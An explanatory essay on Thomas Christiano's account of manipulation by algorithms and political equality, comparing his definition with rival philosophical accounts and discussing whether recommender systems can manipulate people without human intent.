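# Thomas Christiano on Manipulation by Algorithms

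## Christiano's question about algorithms and political equality

Thomas Christiano is a philosopher of democracy who has taught at the University of Arizona since 1990. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996) and *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that democracy rests on the equality of citizens. He asks in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* (2021) what happens to that equality when people with money can use software to decide which political message reaches which citizen.

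Philosophers have mostly discussed manipulation between two people and have judged it by the manipulator's motives. That makes the idea hard to apply to politics, where a campaign addresses millions of strangers and expects to move only a few. Christiano wanted a notion of manipulation that would fit mass politics, solely to explain how some citizens can come to have power over others in a country where everyone has the vote.

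Christiano first presented the paper in November 2019, at a Princeton conference on algorithms and democracy, and twice more in 2020, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024). The *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* published it online in November 2021 and included it in a 2022 special issue on the political philosophy of data and AI. In the issue's introduction, *The Political Philosophy of Data and AI*, Zimmermann, Vredenburgh and Lazar (2022) summarise Christiano as holding that artificial intelligence poses "a serious threat to political equality".

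Christiano describes how "algorithmic communications" can threaten equality under certain social conditions, but he calls the whole argument "extremely speculative". He notes that research on how such messages affect political participation was still at an early stage, and that most of the evidence came from commerce. In a footnote, he cites Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts, who argued in 2018 that algorithmic communications did not yet have an outsized influence on politics.

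Christiano's 2021 paper appears to be his only publication on manipulation by algorithms. In April 2026, the publication list on his University of Arizona profile page, *Thomas D Christiano*, included no later paper on algorithms or AI. The work in progress on his 2024 CV concerns equality, human rights, the duty to vote and fair exchange in markets. Such publication lists are often out of date, though, and the newest entries on this one are from 2024.

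### Equal votes, unequal power

Christiano uses the term "minimally egalitarian democracy" for a system that gives every adult one vote, the right to speak and associate, and the right to run for office. He asks what inequality of power could remain in such a system.

Christiano applies the standard of political equality, which holds that people should have equal shares of effective political power over the society they live in. The one exception he allows is an unequal distribution that leaves the less powerful with more power than they would otherwise have had. The word "effective" matters because a resource such as a vote gives its owner power only if the owner can use it to advance some aim. Christiano compares a voter who lacks the relevant knowledge to someone who owns a car but cannot drive it and has no idea where to go. Such a person can do damage with the car but cannot reliably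 get anywhere.

To show what political equality requires beyond formal rights, Christiano imagines a world in which everyone is fully informed. Each citizen has a considered view of their own interests and of the common good, and knows which politicians and policies would serve them. Formal rights would be enough for complete equality in that world. Actual citizens start out knowing nothing about politics and can hope to become modestly well informed at best, and how hard it is to get even that far varies greatly from person to person.

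This leads Christiano to the idea of informational power, which has two sides. The first is the ability to find and understand political information, which includes working out what one's interests are, how they fit with other people's, and which parties are pursuing them. The second is the ability to spread information, which depends heavily on money. Election campaigns and broadcasting are expensive, and so is targeted messaging, as the fees of the political data firm Cambridge Analytica showed. On what Christiano describes as the usual view, most American campaign money comes from the top tenth of the income distribution, and the top one percent has an outsized influence even within that group. Richer people on average favour redistribution less than poorer people do, so those who pay for political messages often want something different from those who receive them, whether or not the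 payers set out to favour themselves. Someone who is strong on both sides of informational power has, in Christiano's phrase, "a massive advantage" over someone who is weak on both.

Christiano uses low-information rationality, an idea from the economist Anthony Downs's 1957 work, to explain why citizens don't learn more about politics. Gathering information takes time, money and energy, so a sensible person stops when learning more is no longer worth the trouble. Someone looking for an apartment, for example, stops when one more viewing is unlikely to turn up anything better. Most people approach politics the same way because they have jobs to do and families to look after.

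This is reasonable, and in private life it usually works, because people borrow knowledge from one another. A patient who takes a prescribed medicine without having read the trials still acts on good information, because the doctor has it. Citizens likewise rely on friends, colleagues, unions and parties. But the quality of their information then depends on the people they rely on, and some citizens have much better informed people around them than others. Christiano illustrates the difference with a simple model of employers and employees.

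On this view, a gap in knowledge may be a person's own responsibility, rather than an injustice, if they had every chance to learn and did not bother. But Christiano claims that a great many people's surroundings never gave them the means to see what they were missing, and that it would be unreasonable to blame them for failing to look for it.

### Nudges, hypernudges, microtargeting and filtering

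Unequal knowledge is an old problem. What algorithms might add to it depends on a few techniques, most of which were developed in commerce.

The simplest is the nudge, a term that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made popular in 2008. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or their costs. In the standard example, many employees never join a workplace pension if they have to sign up, but far more end up with one if their employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out. Someone who firmly does not want a pension will go without one in either case, so the nudge works only on people who would otherwise never get around to deciding.

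A hypernudge is a nudge that an algorithm keeps adjusting as new data arrive. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, who coined the word, explains it in *‘Hypernudge’* (2017) by comparing a speed hump with the directions in Google Maps. Both steer drivers without compelling them, but the hump is the same for every vehicle, ambulances included, while Google Maps responds to a missed turn by using live traffic data to work out a new route from the car's current position. Danaher (2017), in *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, describes an ordinary nudge as a decision that an official makes once for everybody and revisits slowly, whereas a hypernudge is personal and changes as the software learns from the individual and many other people.

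Microtargeting means sending messages to narrowly selected groups whose data suggest that the messages will influence them. A campaign might send a reminder to vote only to a few thousand supporters who tend to stay at home on election day. It might also send something frightening to people whose data show that they are anxious about crime. Christiano also mentions a hybrid, "digital gerrymandering", in which someone who controls a platform nudges people with chosen characteristics to vote.

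Christiano lists filtering alongside the other two but never defines it. The term usually means using software to select what a person sees from a much larger supply. On Facebook's News Feed, for example, the average user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at about 300, according to 2015 figures that Yeung cites. The ranking therefore largely determined which of their friends' activity they saw.

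Christiano says explicitly that none of these techniques is manipulative in itself. When he buys a philosophy book on Amazon, the site suggests others. He has already read most of them or has no use for them, but he occasionally finds something worthwhile. The seller wants his money, but the suggestions do not bypass his judgment, because he knows the field. For Christiano, manipulation centrally involves knowingly using a flaw in someone's reasoning, and it requires a person who is in a position to be taken advantage of.

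### What is new about algorithms

Advertisers and party workers were influencing people long before recommendation engines existed. Christiano thinks the new methods differ from the old in how much data they use, how precisely a sender can pick out recipients, and how fast the software calculates and updates. These are differences of degree, and he says they may make manipulation worse but could also help a campaign find people who are open to changing their minds.

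Christiano uses a calculation to show that even slight influences add up over a large population. He writes that if a recommender raises the chance of a purchase by .001 percent and reaches ten million people, ten thousand purchases will follow. The correct figure is one hundred, and ten thousand purchases would require an increase of a tenth of one percent. The error makes very weak effects look a hundred times more important than they are, but his general point still holds, because a small influence on a great many people can change a close result.

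Christiano cites other writers, including Yeung and Danaher, who argue that hypernudging is new because it is especially opaque, depends on surveillance, and works on weaknesses in human thinking. He doubts that any of these features sets algorithms apart.

On opacity, Christiano points out that he does not know how the advertisements on his television got there, or why a bookshop owner puts certain books where everybody will see them. He can guess, but he can guess about Amazon too. He grants that complex algorithms are obscure to everyone, including their programmers, but asks whether this obscurity differs in kind from that of a professionally designed election campaign.

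Yeung has a stronger case here than Christiano's reply suggests. She compares hypernudges with ordinary nudges, where a diner can at least notice that the fruit stands in front of the cake. A hypernudge works through a machine-learning system that is "highly opaque" and that trade secrecy usually protects. Christiano compares the same systems with advertising and campaign strategy, which were never very transparent, so to some extent the two are answering different questions. He also does not take up Yeung's point that leaving out relevant information can deceive people, who have almost no way of detecting it. Precision, which Christiano himself counts as one of the new things, brings a kind of opacity with it. Everyone who walks past a bookshop window sees the same window, and a rival candidate can watch a television advertisement and answer it, but a message that goes only to four thousand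 selected voters is much harder for anyone else to answer.

Christiano and Yeung differ on surveillance mostly in degree. Christiano observes that canvassers have always recorded who supports the party so that they can go back and remind those people to vote, while leaving the other side's voters alone. He admits that this is far less intrusive than online tracking. Yeung would add that a hypernudge, unlike a canvasser, uses the data to change what the individual sees next, sends them back to the designer for use elsewhere, and adjusts to trends across the whole population. But this is close to Christiano's own view that scale and updating are what changed, and Yeung's definition of the hypernudge stresses the same features.

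Christiano has a stronger argument about cognitive weakness. Yeung holds that these techniques are manipulative because they deliberately exploit systematic weaknesses in how people decide. Christiano agrees that they often do this. Recommenders benefit from the availability heuristic, the habit of choosing based on whatever came to one's attention most recently, and some political messages rely on confirmation bias, the readiness to believe what fits one's existing opinions. But he objects that the method doesn't require exploiting these weaknesses, since one could also use microtargeting to show people contrary opinions. Yeung's leading example tends to support Christiano, since a driver who follows recalculated directions is usually getting help with something they already wanted to do.

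He says that software rarely serves this better purpose because politics is polarized, and probably also because it has mainly been used in advertising, and that the method of communication is not to blame. He offers little evidence for this beyond remarking that television news and newspapers also show the effects of polarization. He may be right, but a company that earns its money from attention would have reasons to show people what they already like even if politics were less polarized.

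This disagreement affects where to look for a remedy. Yeung concludes that society needs enforceable constraints on the systems themselves. Christiano would also have platforms show people a wider range of opinion, but he focuses mostly on why some people are so much easier to manipulate than others.

### Three harms to democracy

According to Christiano, manipulation affects a democracy in three ways. It weakens people's ability to reason their way to conclusions they could justify to themselves, either by interfering with their reasoning or by depriving them of the tools for it. It also replaces their aims or beliefs with someone else's. If a misleading message frightens a voter into opposing a policy that would have helped her, she has reasoned badly and used her vote to advance someone else's aims. Finally, Christiano thinks each person has an interest in reaching their own understanding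 of what to believe and do, and manipulation sacrifices that interest to the manipulator's interests.

The remaining harm also falls on third parties. Democratic argument is supposed to give citizens some understanding of how life looks to people in other parts of society, and manipulation can obscure that view. A voter who has learned about farm workers only from messages designed to make her angry at them will not weigh their interests properly, and her mistake harms the workers even though nobody manipulated them.

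All of this could happen in a society where everyone manipulated everyone else about equally. That society would be badly governed but not obviously unequal. On Christiano's account, manipulation threatens political equality when people are systematically divided into those who regularly manipulate and those who are regularly manipulated.

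## How Christiano defines manipulation, and the rival definitions

Christiano has to define manipulation before he can say who manipulates whom in a democracy. He takes three definitions from other writers, looks for a counterexample to each, and then proposes a condition of his own.

### Three definitions that Christiano rejects

The first rival definition comes from Sunstein, who in 2016 described manipulation as influence that does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reasoning. Christiano objects that people often reason badly without knowing it and pass their bad reasoning on. Suppose a man honestly believes that crime fell in his city because a new mayor took office, although it was falling just as fast everywhere else, and he talks a friend into voting for the mayor. He has not manipulated his friend, even though she failed to think the matter through properly.

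Whether this defeats Sunstein depends on what "sufficiently engage" means. The friend did think, though she thought badly. If engaging someone's reason only means giving them something to reason about, the man engaged hers, and Sunstein's definition gives the right answer. A plainer difficulty is that many harmless influences hardly engage reason at all. One example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), is dressing up for a date. (Robert Noggle, who wrote this survey and revised it in March 2026, is also the author of one of the rival theories.)

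The second definition comes from the philosopher Allen Wood. As Christiano states it, A manipulates B by undercutting or subverting B's rational abilities. Christiano replies that manipulators sometimes do this, but often they merely use a weakness that is already there. He gives no example at this point, but Moti Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) has a good one. A doctor has decided not to give a ninety-year-old patient an expensive treatment, because she probably has no more than six months to live and others would benefit more. She insists on having it. Instead of arguing, he tells her, truthfully, that 10 percent of patients do not survive the treatment, knowing that "90 percent survive" would have sounded much better. She decides that it is too risky. The doctor has used a bias she already had, without damaging her ability to think.

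A defender of Wood could answer that the patient's reasoning did not work as it should, and that "subvert" need only mean this. Gorin considers this broader reading, under which the doctor's trick would fit Wood's definition after all. Christiano does not discuss it, but if Wood accepted it, his definition would be close to Christiano's.

Christiano takes the third definition from Christian Coons and Michael Weber, who edited a 2014 collection on manipulation. On this view, A manipulates B when A influences B without caring whether B comes to the belief or action in a justified way. But a manipulator may care a good deal about this. A campaign worker might much prefer to win a voter over with the party's housing policy. If she expects that to fail, she might regretfully frighten the voter instead, because she cares more about getting the vote than about the voter's reasons.

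Christiano's other case against the indifference view involves a speaker who gives B an excellent justification but would have used any trick that worked. Christiano calls this speaker a manipulative person but doubts that he is manipulating B, and adds that if it is manipulation, one might call it benign. Gorin thinks that people can manipulate others by giving them good reasons. In one of his examples, someone plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months and spends the time until then earning the victim's trust with sensible advice and sound arguments. He has to leave the country before he can tell the lie, but Gorin holds that the good advice was still manipulative. That seems right, but mostly because of the planned lie. If the speaker had no such plan and was merely the sort of person who would cheat if he had to, it is much less clear that he manipulated anyone.

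### The knowing use of flawed reasoning

Christiano doubts that anyone will find conditions that fit every case of manipulation and nothing else, so he offers only a sufficient condition. A manipulates B when A moves B towards a belief or action through a flawed process of reasoning, knowing that this works because B is unaware of the flaw or unable to correct it. The condition also requires their purposes to conflict, so that without the flaw B would have gone in a direction A did not want.

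In one of Gorin's examples, Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He regularly quotes Scripture in public, though he is very sceptical that God exists. Some voters conclude that he is one of them and vote for him.

The flaw here is a premise that Jones, unlike the voters, knows to be false. Christiano also counts hasty inferences, such as guilt by association, and emotions such as fear, anger or pride when they interfere with reasoning. He thinks that only the emotional kind really subverts B's reasoning, while the other two exploit a weakness in it. Hasty inferences matter in politics because they let a campaign mislead people without saying anything false. Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) describes an advertisement that sets ugly photographs of an opponent to terrifying music while an announcer reads accurate quotations out of context. A strategist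 who knows that viewers will judge the opponent hastily because of the music meets Christiano's condition.

A careful person can reason well from a convincing forgery, so calling a false premise a flaw in someone's reasoning stretches the term. But if the condition didn't count false premises as flaws, it would leave out most lies.

The requirement that A knows about the flaw is the main difference between manipulation and persuasion. The man who honestly credits the mayor with the fall in crime is persuading his friend, if badly, while a strategist who uses the same argument after seeing the national figures is manipulating her. A weakness of the requirement is that it does not cover a campaign that never checks whether its claims are true, since that campaign does not know that they are false. Marcia Baron, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, thinks that recklessness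 about one's methods can be enough for manipulation, which Christiano need not deny.

B must also be unaware of the flaw, as Jones's voters are, or unable to correct it. In another of Gorin's cases, which he takes from Eric Cave, a man who does not want to see a play sets off his companion's compulsion to check the stove. She turns back, and they miss the play, as he intended. She may know that the stove is off and still be unable to keep going.

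The conflict of purpose explains why Christiano does not object to most pension defaults. An employer who enrols everyone automatically is counting on inertia, and he accepts that this involves a kind of manipulation of the employees who stay in only out of inertia, though not of those who stay because they like the plan. But most of them would have chosen a pension given plenty of time and a clear head, so the employer is not steering them away from anything they want. He admits to "some residual problem" but does not think it amounts to a wrong. A harder case would be an employee who on reflection would rather have used the money to pay off a debt, but never gets round to opting out. Christiano limits his verdict to "most cases", and this may be an exception.

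Shops and websites usually nudge people for the seller's benefit, so conflict is more common there. Politics lies in between, because campaigners and voters often share some aims and disagree about others. Christiano regards political persuasion as legitimate when campaigners acknowledge both the shared aims and the possible conflict. He calls it manipulative when they don't acknowledge the conflict, and wrongful when they also use flaws in people's reasoning to get a result those people would reject if they were more rational. A campaigner can therefore be manipulative just by concealing the conflict, a case that Christiano's formal condition doesn't cover.

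### Rival definitions

The definition most similar to this condition is in a 1995 paper on politics by Claudia Mills, whom Christiano does not cite. Mills's manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", and knows that they are bad. Christiano's manipulator can instead simply use a mistake that B is already making. Gorin thinks Mills's definition should be amended to allow this. Unlike Christiano, Mills does not require a conflict of purpose. A doctor who knowingly exaggerates the dangers of smoking to a patient who wants to give up is manipulating the patient on Mills's definition, but does not meet Christiano's condition.

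Noggle (1996) defines manipulation more broadly than Christiano, as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Noggle judges this by the manipulator's own standards, so a campaigner who spreads a true story while believing it is false is manipulating people. Christiano's condition does not apply to that campaigner, because it requires the manipulator to know of a flaw, and here there is none.

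Noggle has since extended the theory to pressure in his book *Manipulation* (2025). He now treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. He argues that nagging or emotional blackmail works when people give in against their better judgment, which is a mistake just as a false belief is. This may not fit every case, since a parent who buys a phone to end a month of nagging may have sensibly judged that peace was worth the money.

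Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. They point out that persuasion and coercion are usually done openly, while people learn of manipulation only afterwards, if at all. They suspect that someone who openly tries to make another person feel guilty has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, answers with several cases, including one borrowed from Gorin. A man is competing for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, without hiding his aim. She relapses and loses the promotion. This is hard to see as a failed attempt at secrecy. Christiano can count the case as manipulation if a craving is a flaw in reasoning, because his condition also covers flaws that people recognize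 but cannot correct.

Other accounts focus on a person's reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gorin proposed in 2018 that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo argued in 2025 that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. Renzo might therefore object to a pension default that works through inertia even if the employees would agree with the result, whereas Christiano would excuse it because they would agree. The survey criticizes these accounts because "reason" has several meanings. For example, a choice may serve someone's interests but make no sense given what they believe. Christiano's account has a smaller version of this problem, since what people would choose without their flaws depends on how much about them one imagines changing.

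In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug under pressure. The patient isn't convinced that it is the best course, but takes it because the doctor will be upset otherwise. Christiano's condition does not apply, because the patient can see the pressure and may weigh it correctly. But he can still agree with most writers on pressure, who say only that it is one way of manipulating people.

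Klenk has the best answer to the regretful manipulator. On his account, someone manipulates by choosing a method of influence without regard to whether it will reveal to the other person any reasons for doing what the manipulator wants. Parents may care very much whether their children have good reasons to go to bed, yet not care whether their method reveals those reasons, as long as it gets the children there. Likewise, the regretful campaign worker chose to frighten the voter because it would work, whatever she would have preferred. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation*, makes the point clearer by asking whether the aim of revealing reasons explains the choice of method. In her case it does not, and her regret doesn't change that.

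This defends the indifference view by making it very broad. Klenk accepts that much ordinary selling would count as manipulation, but replies that manipulation need not be wrong. Christiano wants a condition that picks out a wrong, so this definition is too broad for him. The two are also partly describing different things. Klenk defines what it is to act manipulatively, which depends only on the influencer. Christiano holds that no act manipulates people in itself, because well-informed or cautious people may not fall for it. He can therefore call the speaker with the excellent argument a manipulative person who may not have manipulated anybody.

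Shlomo Cohen rejects the search for a definition. In a 2025 book he treats manipulation as a cluster concept, whose instances resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. They do so through features such as exploiting a weakness, hiding what one is doing and, more generally, operating a person like a mechanism. This view still allows a sufficient condition for some of the clear examples, which is all Christiano seeks, and Sunstein now has a similarly limited aim. In *Manipulation*, an editorial for the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, De Marco and Davies announced a debate between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026, with four more authors to comment in March 2027.

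### A lie, a nag and a warning

Three cases show how the accounts differ. In the first, a party runs an advertisement claiming that its opponent will cut pensions, knowing this is false, and a voter changes sides because of it. In the second, a teenager nags a parent until the parent buys a phone. The third is a cigarette packet with a horrible but accurate picture of a diseased lung. The table shows which of these each account would treat as manipulation.

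| Account | False advertisement | Nagging | Accurate warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Yes | Not covered | No, if the fear suits the danger |
| Sunstein in 2016 | Unclear, as the voter may reason well from the lie | Probably | Probably |
| Mills | Yes | No | No |
| Noggle in 2025 | Yes | Yes, if the parent gives in against their better judgment | No, if the fear suits the danger |
| Susser and colleagues | Yes | No, or only a failed attempt | No |
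| Failure to track reasons | Yes | Unclear | No, if it helps smokers see their reasons |
| Pressure | Not covered | Yes | Not covered |
| Klenk | Yes | Yes, if the teenager only cares what works | Depends on why officials chose the picture |

Nagging is a case of manipulation that doesn't meet Christiano's condition, but this only shows that there are other kinds of manipulation. A counterexample to his account would have to meet the condition without being manipulation. Nagging is a serious problem for Mills and for Susser and colleagues, because they try to define manipulation as a whole.

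The picture warning about smoking is a hard case for anyone who judges an influence only by whether it engages reason, because most smokers already know the facts and the picture works by upsetting them. Christiano can say that emotional appeals sometimes help people to see things properly, and that many smokers want to stop anyway. But he does not explain how to tell fear that interferes with reasoning from fear that helps it. Noggle's idea that an emotion should suit the situation would provide a way to do so.

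### A bluff in poker

A better test of a sufficient condition is a case that meets it but seems innocent, such as a bluff in poker. A player with bad cards bets heavily so that her opponent will think she has good ones. He believes it and folds a hand that would have won. He has relied on a false premise, and she knows that the bluff works only because he cannot see her cards. Without the mistake, he would have stayed in. The bluff meets every part of the condition, but she has not wronged him.

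Christiano might answer that the opponent's reasoning was not flawed. A strong player estimates how often such a bet is a bluff, and he can be right to fold even when he had the better hand. But a weaker player who simply believes the bet does make a mistake, and bluffing him is not wrong either.

The better explanation is that both players agreed to a game in which bluffing is allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says it is reasonable to think that trickery in games is not wrong at all. Christiano calls his condition sufficient for wrongful manipulation, but it does not mention agreement, so it is not quite sufficient for that, though it may well be sufficient for manipulation. He could repair it by adding that B has not agreed to this sort of influence.

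That would not deal with emergencies. The same survey describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. The interrogator seems justified, though the terrorist has agreed to nothing. Reading "wrongful" as "there is a moral reason against the act" is enough to handle this case, because saving many lives can outweigh that reason.

The exception for games probably covers some of what campaigns do to each other. A party that pretends to concentrate on one region to make its rival waste money there is bluffing another player. But the voter who believed the advertisement about pensions had not agreed to be bluffed.

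## Whether an algorithm can manipulate when nobody intends it

The party that ran the false advertisement about pensions knew what it was doing. But software selects much of what people see online, using patterns it has found in data, and the engineers often can't tell why it showed a particular item to a particular person. Christiano's condition for wrongful manipulation requires someone to know about the flaw in another person's reasoning, so it doesn't cover cases where nobody does.

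For mass politics, Christiano added a second notion, objective manipulation, which demands less of the manipulator.

### Objective manipulation

Objective manipulation starts when a person or group sets in motion a process that influences people by exploiting flaws in their reasoning. Whoever starts the process doesn't have to write any of the messages or know which weakness each one exploits. A party treasurer who pays a consultancy to train a model that picks out voters has set such a process in motion. A false rumour that arises and spreads among honest people isn't objective manipulation, because nobody set such a process in motion.

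The process must also leave people with a poorer grasp of the reasons that bear on their decision. Someone must intend this effect, or it must be one that "at least is welcomed". Christiano does not say who has to welcome it, but he presumably means whoever started the process. Nobody can welcome an effect without at least suspecting it, so this clause requires some knowledge that the rest of the definition does not.

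The manipulator aims at many people impersonally and expects to move only a few. The expected number is the number of people reached multiplied by the average chance of moving each one. Suppose the chance is 0.1 percent for each of ten million people, as Christiano's figure of ten thousand requires. The message then fails with 999 of every thousand people, and the sender cannot predict which one it will move. Yet if people respond independently, the total moved will be between 9,800 and 10,200 about nineteen times in twenty. The true range would be wider because real people talk to each other and watch the same news. In a two-candidate contest, ten thousand voters who switch sides change the margin by twenty thousand votes. At Christiano's .001 percent, the margin would change by two hundred, which matters only in an extremely close race.

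The knowing-use condition does not fit this situation well, because it concerns what A knows about B, and here A may know nothing about any particular B.

Christiano adds that the people affected must not be responsible for what happened to them. Suppose a campaign sends the same misleading message to a lawyer who could have checked it in a minute and to a warehouse worker who had no means of judging it, and both believe it. Only the worker is a victim of objective manipulation. Christiano distinguishes the two because he is concerned with political equality, and he thinks that people who carelessly let themselves be carried away are a problem for public debate rather than for equality. The distinction would be strange in a general theory of manipulation, since the campaign treated both people alike.

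Objective manipulation still requires a manipulator. Christiano traces an algorithm's part in manipulation to the ends "that the programmer set" for it. He also thinks that schools and jobs produce unequal political knowledge without anyone having to plan it, but that objective manipulation occurs only when agents exploit that inequality. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) cites him on people who use AI to manipulate others, and treats systems that manipulate without human intent as a separate subject. This is a fair reading of him. But the end a programmer sets does not determine the means, so a system programmed to increase viewing time may do so in a way the programmer never considered.

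### A recommender that learns to use fear

Suppose that a video service trains its recommender only to keep people watching. The software tries different videos on different users and shows each user more of whatever keeps them watching. Some users who watch a video of a burglary go on to watch one of a street attack, and within a few months they see little except crime. They conclude that their city is becoming dangerous, although crime there is falling, and some of them vote for a candidate who promises longer sentences. The company's staff see only that people are watching for longer.

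The viewers make a hasty inference, because they judge the whole city by videos that the software picked for their effect. Their purposes also conflict with the company's, since many of them would have stopped watching sooner if they had thought about it. But the company doesn't know that its recommender works through this mistake, so it does not meet Christiano's condition for wrongful manipulation. The company also doesn't care how anyone votes. Even if it knew all this, it would be manipulating people into watching, and the damage to their political judgment would be a side effect.

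Objective manipulation comes closer to fitting this case. The company set the process in motion, and the process takes advantage of a flaw and reaches millions of people impersonally. If we also assume that the viewers could not have known better, the only missing condition is that someone intends or welcomes the effect on their judgment. An analyst could then work out what is happening and tell the managers, who leave the recommender as it is because the viewing figures are so good. If this counts as welcoming the effect, objective manipulation begins on the day of that decision, although the software, the videos and the viewers have not changed.

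If the managers regret the effect, a literal reading of "welcomed" would excuse them. Christiano can hardly want that, since he argues, against the indifference view, that people can manipulate others with regret. It is better to read the clause as covering anyone who knows of the effect and accepts it for the sake of its benefits.

Christiano has some reason to make so much depend on what the managers know, because political equality is about the power that some people have over others. Before the analyst's report, the company was harming its viewers much as a factory harms people downstream when its owners don't know that its waste is poisonous. This is bad, but it is not obviously an exercise of power over them. But a company could then avoid the charge of manipulation by never asking for such a report.

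In the March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle discusses a similar algorithm that tries out content and notifications and keeps whatever increases some behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. He sets out several possible answers without choosing one. Philosophers could stop requiring intention, or keep the requirement and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone. They could say it manipulates people only in a looser sense. They could define manipulation by a lack of concern for how an influence works, as Klenk does, or blame designers who took too little care to prevent manipulative effects.

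The smallest change to Christiano's account would be to include careless designers, so that manipulation requires someone to intend the effect, welcome it or negligently allow it. The video service would then be manipulating people even before the report, if it ought to have checked. But a company that had checked carefully and missed the problem would not be manipulating its viewers, even though they would be no better off.

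Allowing for unconscious intentions doesn't help. The same entry describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, without realising that she is trying to make them feel guilty. Unlike Joan, the video company has no unconscious intention, because it has no hidden wish to frighten anyone.

### Manipulation without intention

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson explore a more radical answer in "Manipulative machines", a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), edited by Jongepier and Klenk. They begin with accounts that define manipulation by the kind of influence rather than the influencer's state of mind. Wood, for example, thinks the free market and advertising can manipulate people as institutions, even when no person or group is the manipulator. If manipulation is influence that bypasses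 or subverts people's reasoning, a recommender can manipulate people too.

But something can give a person a false belief and a groundless fear without manipulating them. In one of Pepp and colleagues' examples, Jane is superstitious about cracks in the pavement. She mistakes a thin line of mud for a crack and is frightened, but the mud has not manipulated her. People can also influence others by accident in this way. Daniel has left a destructive relationship that centred on heavy drinking. When he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, he is overcome by a desire to drink, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

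In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University post about the chapter, they deal with these cases by requiring that a feature or behaviour's tendency to bypass people's reasoning help to explain why it is there. The stranger's face doesn't meet this requirement, since it would have been the same whatever its effect on Daniel. The recommender does, since it shows crime videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would have rationally chosen. The requirement suits machine learning because training keeps behaviours that work. Noggle lists the chapter under the view that machines manipulate in a looser sense. The chapter explores that view among others, but the post defends the claim that machines literally manipulate.

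The requirement probably still counts too many things as manipulation. Chain letters that threaten bad luck keep circulating because they frighten people into copying them, so on this view they manipulate their readers, even if everyone who copied them sincerely believed the threat. A baby's cry may be a worse counterexample, if it evolved to be hard to ignore because it makes parents act before they think.

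Pepp and colleagues also consider choosing whichever concept of manipulation would be most useful, so they could reply that a concept that helps people identify harmful software might be worth a few odd results. But Christiano wants to know who has power over whom, and learning that the manipulator is an algorithm doesn't help him much. The Cardiff University post at least identifies who should act, since it holds that companies must take precautions before releasing such systems.

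### Manipulation as the result of injustice

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) starts from the person who is manipulated. His earlier account described how manipulators act, and he now argues that people can be manipulated even when nobody acts that way. On his new account, a belief or action is manipulated if and only if, and because, an injustice explains it in the right way. He imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago is a machine. Othello would have the same complaint about how he came to believe that Desdemona was unfaithful, whether or not the machine had intentions.

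The words "in the right way" exclude some cases. In one, which Klenk borrows from the philosopher David Enoch, kidnappers keep a woman in a cellar with almost nothing but a piano, and she comes to love playing it. Injustice is part of the history of her passion, but the passion is not manipulated, because she would have developed it in similar circumstances without the injustice.

Klenk uses Miranda Fricker's work to argue that an injustice need not have a culprit. Before people had the concept of sexual harassment, for instance, many women could not properly explain what was happening to them. Their inability to explain it was an injustice, though no particular person was inflicting it. Klenk then supposes that people are entitled to the truth. If so, a recommender that makes false beliefs more likely contributes to violating that entitlement, and the viewers who wrongly think that crime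 is rising have been manipulated, whatever the company knows.

One drawback, which Klenk accepts, is that nobody can apply the account without a theory of justice. People who disagree about whether a video service owes its users an accurate picture of their city will also disagree about whether it manipulates them.

The account also seems too broad. Klenk says that if a city's underpasses are so low that some citizens cannot get to a public beach, the architecture manipulates those citizens. It would be more natural to say it keeps them out. Similarly, a man who hands his wallet to a robber does so because of an injustice and otherwise would not, but the robber has coerced him, not manipulated him. Klenk himself distinguishes coercion from manipulation, so his definition needs to say more about how the injustice works.

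Klenk's account raises a further difficulty for Christiano, who thinks that unequal opportunities to understand politics are themselves unjust. On that account, a worker who votes against her own interests because she never had those opportunities might already count as manipulated, even if nobody had sent her a message. Christiano would say that the injustice makes her vulnerable, but that she is manipulated only when someone else takes advantage of her vulnerability. It seems better to distinguish the injustice from the manipulation, because otherwise almost any political mistake with an unjust background would count as manipulation.

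### Small effects on large groups

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, doubt that the effect on individuals is the main problem. They distinguish objections to what one party does to another from structural objections, which concern how a practice distributes power, knowledge and resources. They agree that targeted advertising sometimes manipulates individuals by preying on their emotions or biases, but cite research suggesting that it seldom changes what a given person does. They add that little is usually at stake for that person. For example, someone who stays at home on election day because of an advertisement has almost certainly not changed the result.

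Benn and Lazar use the term "stochastic manipulation" for influence that is unlikely to change any one person's behaviour but makes a real difference to a group's. They worry mainly that it gives a few people too much power over everyone else. They also think it damages public debate even when it fails, because citizens who believe their opponents are under someone else's control have little reason to argue with them in good faith.

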